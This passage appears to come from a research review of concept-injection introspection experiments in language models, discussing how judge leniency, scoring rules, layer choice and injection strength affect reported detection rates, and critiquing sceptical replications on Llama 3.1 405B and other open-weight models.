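Lenient judging can inflate scores for broad concepts, which have more acceptable answers than narrow ones. Suppose a model ignores the vector and says "apple" on 20% of trials and "dog" on 10%. Under exact matching, "fruit", "animals" and "garlic" all score zero. If the judge accepts any member of a category, "fruit" scores 20% and "animals" 10%, while "garlic" still scores zero. This could have happened with Qwen. "Apple" wasn't one of the 821 concepts, but "fruit", "lemon" and "cherry" were, and the judge's instructions would allow "apple" for all three.

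Abstract nouns may benefit in a similar way, because a judge could accept "calm", "harmony" or "balance" for "peace", but few words other than "pencil" for "pencils". Some of Opus 4.1's advantage on abstract nouns might therefore come from the judge. Scoring the same replies by exact match would show how much, though it would also reject good paraphrases. A better check is to shuffle the labels and see how often the judge accepts replies to other concepts as "peace". Subtracting that rate corrects for both the reader's defaults and the breadth of the concept.

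In another experiment, Lindsey's grader had to pick which of ten words was closest to the model's reply. Chance accuracy is therefore 10% on average, but it varies by word. A model that always replied "apple" would score well when the injected concept was "vegetables" and badly when it was "algorithms".

The scoring rule matters less when the concepts are picturable objects and the answer must be one word. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma's naming rate was 31.3% by exact match, 33.3% with a language model as judge, and 34.7% by a closest-label rule, which accepted an answer if it was closer in meaning to the right label than to any of the other 149. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's rate was 6.0% by exact match and 10.0% by the closest-label rule. People who checked 307 answers from all the models agreed more with exact matching than with the closest-label rule.

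A near miss can also be hard to interpret. Thompson and colleagues' trained model answered "perspicuity" when the concept was "perception". They treat the two words as close in meaning, but both also begin with "per", so the model may have picked up part of the spelling.

### Sceptical replications

*Introspection or entropy?* tested whether 14 open-weight models could recognise an injected concept without having to name it. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they detected an injected thought about oceans. In some trials the injected vector was for "oceans", and in others it was for a very different concept, such as "masquerades". A model that could recognise the concept should lean more towards "yes" when the vector matched the question. Across 50 concepts, no model showed a statistically significant difference.

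The post concludes that correct names come from "concept leakage", its term for the vector's direct push towards the word. The yes-or-no format tests this well, because a push towards "oceans" can't supply a yes or no. But the test covered seven depths, from 14% of the way through each model to the last layer, and five strengths. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma named concepts well only in a narrow range of depths and strengths, so an average over all the settings could hide a real effect at the best one.

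In a reply to the post, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team objected that if the vector stays on while the model answers, naming can't be separated from steering. Their own test removes the vector before the answer, and the model can still identify some of the concepts. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the injection still has effects in that test, but they point out that this doesn't mean the model recognises those effects as something that happened to its own state.

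*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 injection trials on one of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald used. The author tested only "love" and "all caps" and concedes that these may be hard concepts for Llama. If detection rates varied as much between concepts in Llama as they do in Gemma, two random words would both have rates below 32% about a quarter of the time.

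The choice of layer may matter even more. The main test used injections at layer 84 of 126, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from this model at layer 30, and at layer 80 the model named only 0.7% of concepts. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and there would be about a 6% chance of getting none.
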